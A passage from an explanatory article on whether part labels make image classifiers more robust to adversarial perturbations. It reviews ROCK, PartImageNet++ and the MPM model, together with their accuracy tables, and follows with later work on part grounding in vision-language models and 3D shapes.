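Drawing outlines is expensive, so the researchers also tried rougher labels. A box around each part gave 84.1% clean accuracy and 39.7% under attack, close to the results with full outlines. Marking only the center of each part gave 82.6% and 39.7%. On PASCAL-Part, which has far fewer images, boxes were much less effective than outlines, and clean accuracy was 11 points lower.

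Pseudo-labels worked even better. The researchers trained a segmentation model on human-drawn part outlines for about 2,000 photographs, then used it to outline the parts in the other 18,000. A part model trained on this mixture reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 39.8% under attack, nearly the same as with human-drawn outlines for all 20,000. Training on only the 2,000 human-outlined photographs gave 78.7% and 38.9%.

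They then added 20,000 more ImageNet photographs that had class labels but no human-drawn outlines. ResNet-50's accuracy under attack rose from 37.7% to 41.9%, a larger gain than came from switching to a part model on the original photographs. The part model also improved with the extra images, reaching 44.5% accuracy under attack and 87.1% clean accuracy with pseudo-labels. More data and more detailed labels thus helped in combination, which gives some support to Yuille's view that data alone is an inefficient route to robustness.

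### ROCK and its rules for joining parts

In another model, the arrangement of parts has a direct role. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, built ROCK, which segments parts and then checks whether the right ones touch. For a bird, the head, wings, tail and feet should each touch the body. ROCK keeps the largest connected patch of each part, discards stray fragments, and scores every class c by the formula

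S_c = Σ N_r · m_r · P_r / Σ N_r

where the sums run over the class's rules r. N_r is the number of times the two parts touch in the training images, so common connections count for more. m_r is 1 if the two parts touch in the new image and 0 if they don't. P_r adds up the segmenter's confidence over the pixels of both parts. Suppose a class had two rules, with counts of 90 and 30, and only the first was satisfied, with P_r = 200. Its score would be 90 × 200 / 120 = 150. The class with the highest score wins.

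Li and colleagues tested ROCK on 125 PartImageNet classes, which is harder than telling 11 super-categories apart. They left out the cars, partly because side mirrors are too small to segment well. Their baselines included ResNet-50, the larger ResNeXt-101, and a network almost identical to ROCK's segmenter but trained only to name the object. For adversarial training, they used the strongest of the four versions they tried. The figures are percentages.

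| Model | Clean, ordinary training | Attack limit 0.5/255 | Attack limit 1/255 | Clean, adversarial training | Attack limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.1 | 19.3 | 3.5 | 52.6 | 11.5 |
| ROCK's network without parts | 66.3 | 22.2 | 4.8 | 53.5 | 9.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 66.2 | 19.3 | 2.7 | 55.0 | 14.2 |
| ROCK | 66.7 | 28.7 | 9.2 | 54.5 | 17.3 |

ROCK was the most robust model under every attack reported, with little or no loss of accuracy on clean images. With ordinary training, it resists only tiny changes, one-sixteenth to one-eighth of the limit that Sitawarin's team used, so the results are compatible with the 0.0% that the team's part models scored.

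In the same paper, the researchers gave pictures of people the texture of dogs and had the models label each one "person" or "dog." ResNet-50 chose "person" for 22.8% of them and ROCK for 45.9%. ROCK relied more on shape than ResNet-50 did, but it still labeled slightly more than half of the pictures "dog."

ROCK also did fairly well with parts that no person had labelled. An unsupervised method found reasonable parts for 45 of the 125 classes, and the researchers derived the rules from how often those parts touched. On these classes, accuracy at a limit of 0.5/255 was 35.0%, compared with 37.6% for human-drawn parts and 30.0% for the network without parts. Clean accuracy fell more, from 69.1% with human-drawn parts to 61.0%. The unsupervised method failed on the other 80 classes, sometimes marking "parts" that were not on the object.

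ROCK's rules also make its robustness harder to measure. Strong attacks work by calculating how each small change to the image would affect the model's score. But two parts either touch or they don't, so a small change often has no visible effect on m_r until the connection suddenly breaks. Without that guidance, an attack may fail to find a harmful change even though one exists. Xiao Li and Xiaolin Hu, who had helped create ROCK, warned with their colleagues in the PartImageNet++ paper that its robustness may be overestimated for this reason. Sitawarin's team had avoided the problem by building their models entirely from steps that let an attacker calculate these effects.

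The original ROCK paper addresses this concern. It describes five attacks designed for ROCK, one of which ignores the rule check, and reports the lowest accuracy that any of them produced. No single attack of the five was the most effective in every test. The paper also includes attacks that use only the model's outputs, so they don't depend on gradients. If the rules had merely hidden ROCK's weaknesses, these attacks should have done better than the others. Instead, one of them left ROCK with 35.9% accuracy at a limit of 4/255, while the best of the five custom attacks had cut it to 10.7% at the smaller limit of 1/255. This makes a large overestimate less likely, but an untried attack could still do better.

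At a limit of 0.5/255, a version of ROCK that segmented whole objects scored 24.9%. Segmenting parts without checking any rules raised this to 27.9%, and the full model with its rules reached 31.3%. Of these gains, only the last 3.4 points, which came from checking how the parts fit together, depend on the disputed step. The rules also lowered clean accuracy from 69.8% to 66.7%.

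## Do the gains hold on the whole of ImageNet, and do they depend on parts?

After ROCK, Xiao Li and Xiaolin Hu tested part labels on the standard ImageNet collection, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training photographs. Most of the classes had no part labels, so nobody could compare part-based models with the best conventional ones on the full collection. Li and colleagues presented a dataset to fill this gap, PartImageNet++, at ECCV in 2024 and published an extended version in January 2026. No one who created PartImageNet was involved.

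### Labels for a thousand classes

PartImageNet++ has 100 labelled photographs per class and 406,364 part masks. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on it, or about five minutes per new photograph. To decide on an object's parts, Li and colleagues consulted Wikidata, a public database, which lists a hammer's parts as handle, striker and hammerhead. Where Wikidata was unclear, volunteers said which parts mattered to them in recognizing the object, such as a ram's horns. A flatworm is hard to divide, so the whole animal counts as one part.

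To save money, Li and colleagues reused PartImageNet's labels for 90 of its 158 classes and redid the other 68. They rejected the labels for every snake, car, airplane and bottle class because the parts were too coarse. PartImageNet's cars, for example, have a body, tires and side mirrors but no windows. These four groups make up 41 of the 68 classes, by the counts in PartImageNet's repository. The other 27 either lacked a part that the team considered important, such as the ram's horns, or had fewer than 100 labelled photographs. Most of the rejections therefore concern how finely PartImageNet divides objects, not how accurately its annotators drew the outlines. The team also claims that its labels are better in general, but supports this mainly with side-by-side pictures. Its objection that PartImageNet consists mostly of animals is harder to dispute.

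The new labels are not always fine either. The paper's breakdown gives only one or two part masks to 46% of the images. (The breakdown can't be quite right, since it allows at most about 3.3 masks per image and the totals give 4.1.)

PartImageNet++ also gives each class its own part names, about 3,300 in all. A cat's head and a dog's head are separate categories, whereas PartImageNet has one set of names for all quadrupeds. Training on these labels as they stand does little to make a model learn one head detector for many animals, the kind of reuse Yuille expects from parts.

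### How MPM learns from parts

Li and colleagues used the labels to train a model called MPM, short for Multi-scale Part-supervised Model.

1. They trained a segmentation model, Mask R-CNN, on the human-drawn outlines.
2. That model outlined the parts in the remaining 1.2 million training photographs. Since ImageNet gives the class of each photograph, the program could rule out parts of other classes, so that a cat never received a radio's button. These outlines are the pseudo-labels.
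3. The recognition network is a ResNet-50, which turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into coarser and coarser grids of features. The team attached small extra layers to the last three grids, which have 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 positions. At each resolution, the extra layers have to predict the part masks.
4. The network trained on adversarial examples with a limit of 4/255. Its loss was L = L_class + L_seg, with equal weight on the two terms.
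5. After training, the team removed the extra layers. An ordinary ResNet-50 remains, no larger or slower than one trained without parts.

### Gains of about one point

The table compares MPM's accuracy, in percent, with that of the same network trained the same way without masks and that of a version trained on whole-object masks. An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of all the changes, and an ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of their squares, so unlike the 4/255 and 8/255 limits, both let an attacker alter a few pixels a lot. The networks were trained only against the 4/255 attack.

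| Masks in training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 38.1 | 12.6 | 5.0 | 21.6 |
| Whole objects | 67.5 | 37.3 | – | 6.0 | 23.6 |
| Parts (MPM) | 67.8 | 39.1 | 13.6 | 6.2 | 24.3 |

Averaged over the four attacks, part masks raised accuracy from 19.3% to 20.8%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. This 1.5-point gain is larger than the margin of error, which Li and colleagues put at less than half a point for these averages. But their improved training recipe alone added more, raising the average by 2.2 points from the 17.1% of the best earlier ResNet-50 in their comparison.

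The gains on other kinds of difficult images are about as small. With adversarial training, part masks raised average accuracy on 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, from 34.9% to 36.4%. On four sets of unfamiliar images, including sketches and photographs repainted in the style of artworks, they raised it from 24.6% to 25.2%. They added only 0.1 points on the repainted photographs, which test whether a model relies on shape more than texture.

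Li and colleagues also compared the network's mistakes with those of people looking at the same distorted images. Their main measure, error consistency, is 0 if the two agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they agree completely. Adversarial training raised it from 0.195 to 0.252, and adding parts raised it to 0.261. Most of the improvement therefore came from adversarial training, though Li and colleagues take the result as support for the idea that human vision works through parts.

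In few-shot learning, part labels helped about as much as they had on PartImageNet. With one photograph per new class, they raised DeepEMD's accuracy from 62.8% to 64.0%. Adding branches for the three largest parts raised Meta-Baseline's accuracy from 73.8% to 74.7%.

### Why the earlier gains were larger

Sitawarin and colleagues had found gains of more than ten points on PartImageNet's 11 super-categories. Their figures are not directly comparable with MPM's, because they used a limit of 8/255, about 20,000 training photographs and models with two stages. Some of their largest gains also came from TRADES, which Li and colleagues didn't use.

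Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a two-stage model of Sitawarin's kind on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It reached 67.3% clean accuracy and 38.7% under attack at 4/255, against 67.1% and 38.1% for the network without parts. The gain in clean accuracy was only 0.2 points, compared with 11 points for the same kind of model on the 11 super-categories under standard adversarial training.

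The most likely reason is that the network already learns more from the class labels when there are 1,000 classes and over a million photographs. But the effect also appears on a smaller collection with 200 classes and 100,000 photographs, where MPM raised accuracy by 1.1 points on clean images and 0.9 points under attack.

Li and colleagues also tested a version of MPM, trained at 8/255, on the 11 super-categories. It scored 91.4% on clean images and 43.7% under attack, compared with 85.6% and 39.4% for Sitawarin's grid model. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison because the training data differ. They give no score for their own network without parts on this task, so the improvement may have little to do with parts.

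### Part masks against object masks

At 4/255, the network was 38.1% accurate with no masks, 37.3% with whole-object masks and 39.1% with part masks. The 1.8-point difference between the two kinds of mask must come from how the part masks divide the object, as in the PartImageNet team's deep supervision experiment.

Parts contribute less to the gains under the other attacks, which the network had not trained on. Object masks account for 1.0 of the 1.2 points gained under the ℓ1 attack and 2.0 of the 2.7 under the ℓ2 attack, so most of the benefit came from learning where the object is.

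The gain from parts also depends on the network's design. Accuracy at 4/255 was 36.9% with part masks at only the coarsest resolution and 37.1% with the two coarsest, both below the 38.1% of the network without parts. It was also 36.9% with all three resolutions but without the connections that pass information from the coarse grids back to the fine ones. Not counting the two-stage model, part labels therefore made the network less robust in three of the four versions that Li and colleagues tried. They may have tuned the weaker versions less carefully, but adding part labels doesn't automatically help.

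The human-drawn outlines were not enough on their own either. Without pseudo-labels for the other photographs, clean accuracy fell to 65.5% and accuracy at 4/255 to 33.0%, five points below the network without parts. Li and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to the labelled photographs, which are fewer than one in ten of the total. Pseudo-labels had also helped Sitawarin's team.

### What the theory of finer labels predicts

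According to the *Feature Averaging* theorem, finer labels can protect a network by keeping it from averaging the clusters within a class. If a network does average them, an attacker can push an image against that average and weaken the evidence from every cluster at once. To test this on real images, Li and colleagues (not the group that made MPM) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, into two. They trained one network on the two merged labels and another on the original ten, then converted the second network's answers into the same two classes. The network trained on ten labels resisted attack better, even with ordinary training.

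This might also explain why parts add so little on ImageNet. A label such as "quadruped" covers animals that look very different, and part names help to separate them. A network trained on 1,000 class labels already has to learn many of those distinctions.

The theory fits the mask experiments less well. Object masks helped under the ℓ2 attack, the kind the theorem covers, even though the theory predicts no benefit from masks that don't divide a class into anything finer. The group that proved the theorem also constructed a network that classifies the finer labels almost perfectly and is still easy to attack, so finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. In the proof, robustness depends on which solution training finds. None of the group's experiments used part masks.

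### Robustness without visible parts

When the team removes MPM's part layers, it loses the visible masks that make a two-stage model interpretable. Someone could keep the layers and inspect their masks, but the classifier doesn't use those masks, so an accurate wheel mask would not show that the model answered "car" because of the wheel.

Robustness and interpretability are therefore separate here, although Yuille expects them to come together. The two-stage model, which keeps the parts visible, was only 0.4 points less accurate than MPM under attack and 0.5 points less accurate on clean images, but it needed 60.9 million parameters instead of 25.6 million.

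PartImageNet can also help researchers check explanations of models that were not designed around parts. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) uses PartImageNet's masks to test vision-language models, which take images and text together. It checks whether the image region a method links to a word, such as the name of a part, matches the outline a person drew. A good match shows that the model can connect the word with the right place, but not that it recognizes the object by that part.

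### How well general models find parts

Vision-language models and general segmentation models now outline whole objects well from a written description, but they are worse at parts. In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on about 14,000 parts in PartImageNet photographs, scoring each model by its mean intersection over union across all the parts. SAM 3, a model from Meta that outlines whatever a short phrase names, scored 53.9, and most vision-language models scored between 30 and 46. On PASCAL-Part images, SAM 3 scored 85.3 for whole objects and 33.1 for parts. The model card in *SAM 3* (2025) excludes complex text queries from the model's intended use, so it may be at some disadvantage with phrases like "cat's tail".

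Mehrab and colleagues then trained a small vision-language model to locate the whole object, look for the part inside it, and check the result. The training data consisted of 1,200 part-focused photographs and 7,000 general examples, with no images or labels from PartImageNet. The model scored 56.9 on PartImageNet, compared with 22.0 when it was given the instructions without the training. It works from the object down to the parts, the opposite direction from Yuille's compositional models.

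In *PARTONOMY*, Blume, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested models on more specialized parts, such as the spraying rig of an agricultural plane. Three existing vision-language models scored between 5 and 7, partly because they often produced no mask at all. After further training on labels from PartImageNet, PASCAL-Part and PACO, they scored between 34 and 37. This suggests that much of their weakness came from a lack of suitable training. Both studies tested fairly small open models, so they don't show how well the largest commercial models find parts.

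Blume and colleagues also varied the order of the questions. Every model named the object more accurately, by 7 to 19 points, when it first chose a list of the visible parts than when it named the object first, as one would expect from Yuille's argument. But the models chose from five written lists, and a list that mentions a spraying rig is a strong hint, so the gain may come more from the text than from seeing the parts.

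Learning parts can also help a model outline whole objects. Miao, Zaech and colleagues (2025), in *LangHOPS*, found that training on parts raised their model's average precision on whole objects by 5.4 points, a larger effect than the PartImageNet team had found. They also point out that an earlier model trained on PASCAL-Part's eyes, noses and ears did poorly on PartImageNet's coarser parts. Some of the low scores for general models may likewise reflect differences in what counts as a part.

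### Yuille's later work on parts

Yuille's group has since faced the problem of inconsistent part definitions in 3D shapes. *Name That Part* (Paul, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), with Yuille as last author, describes a model that divides a 3D shape into parts and names them. The model matches each candidate part to a description of what the part is for, so a chair seat is "the horizontal surface where a person sits". This helps it distinguish a door handle from a mug handle, which share a name but differ in shape and use. The team combined the part names from three datasets into one list of 1,794 parts. They also used the model to propose labels for a new dataset of 8,450 objects, and people then checked the labels. The paper's motivating examples are robots that grasp handles and designers who edit 3D models, rather than robust recognition, which was the original reason for PartImageNet.

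In their overview *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, Yuille and Kersten (2026) treat part-based models mostly as history. They recall that these models outperformed neural networks on small datasets, but that neural networks did better once ImageNet arrived. They attribute both adversarial examples and failures on unfamiliar images to datasets too small for the complexity of natural images. They think datasets for some tasks may become large enough for a model to work on almost all real-world images. Yuille and Liu were much more doubtful in 2018, when they made an exception only for special cases such as medical scans.

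Yuille still argues for structure. He and Kersten call vision-language models black boxes whose failures nobody can interpret, and conjecture that responsible AI will need "structured representations, and 3D world models" of objects and how they interact. They want systems with understandable failures and performance guarantees, much as Yuille and Liu did, but they do not propose using part labels to get them.
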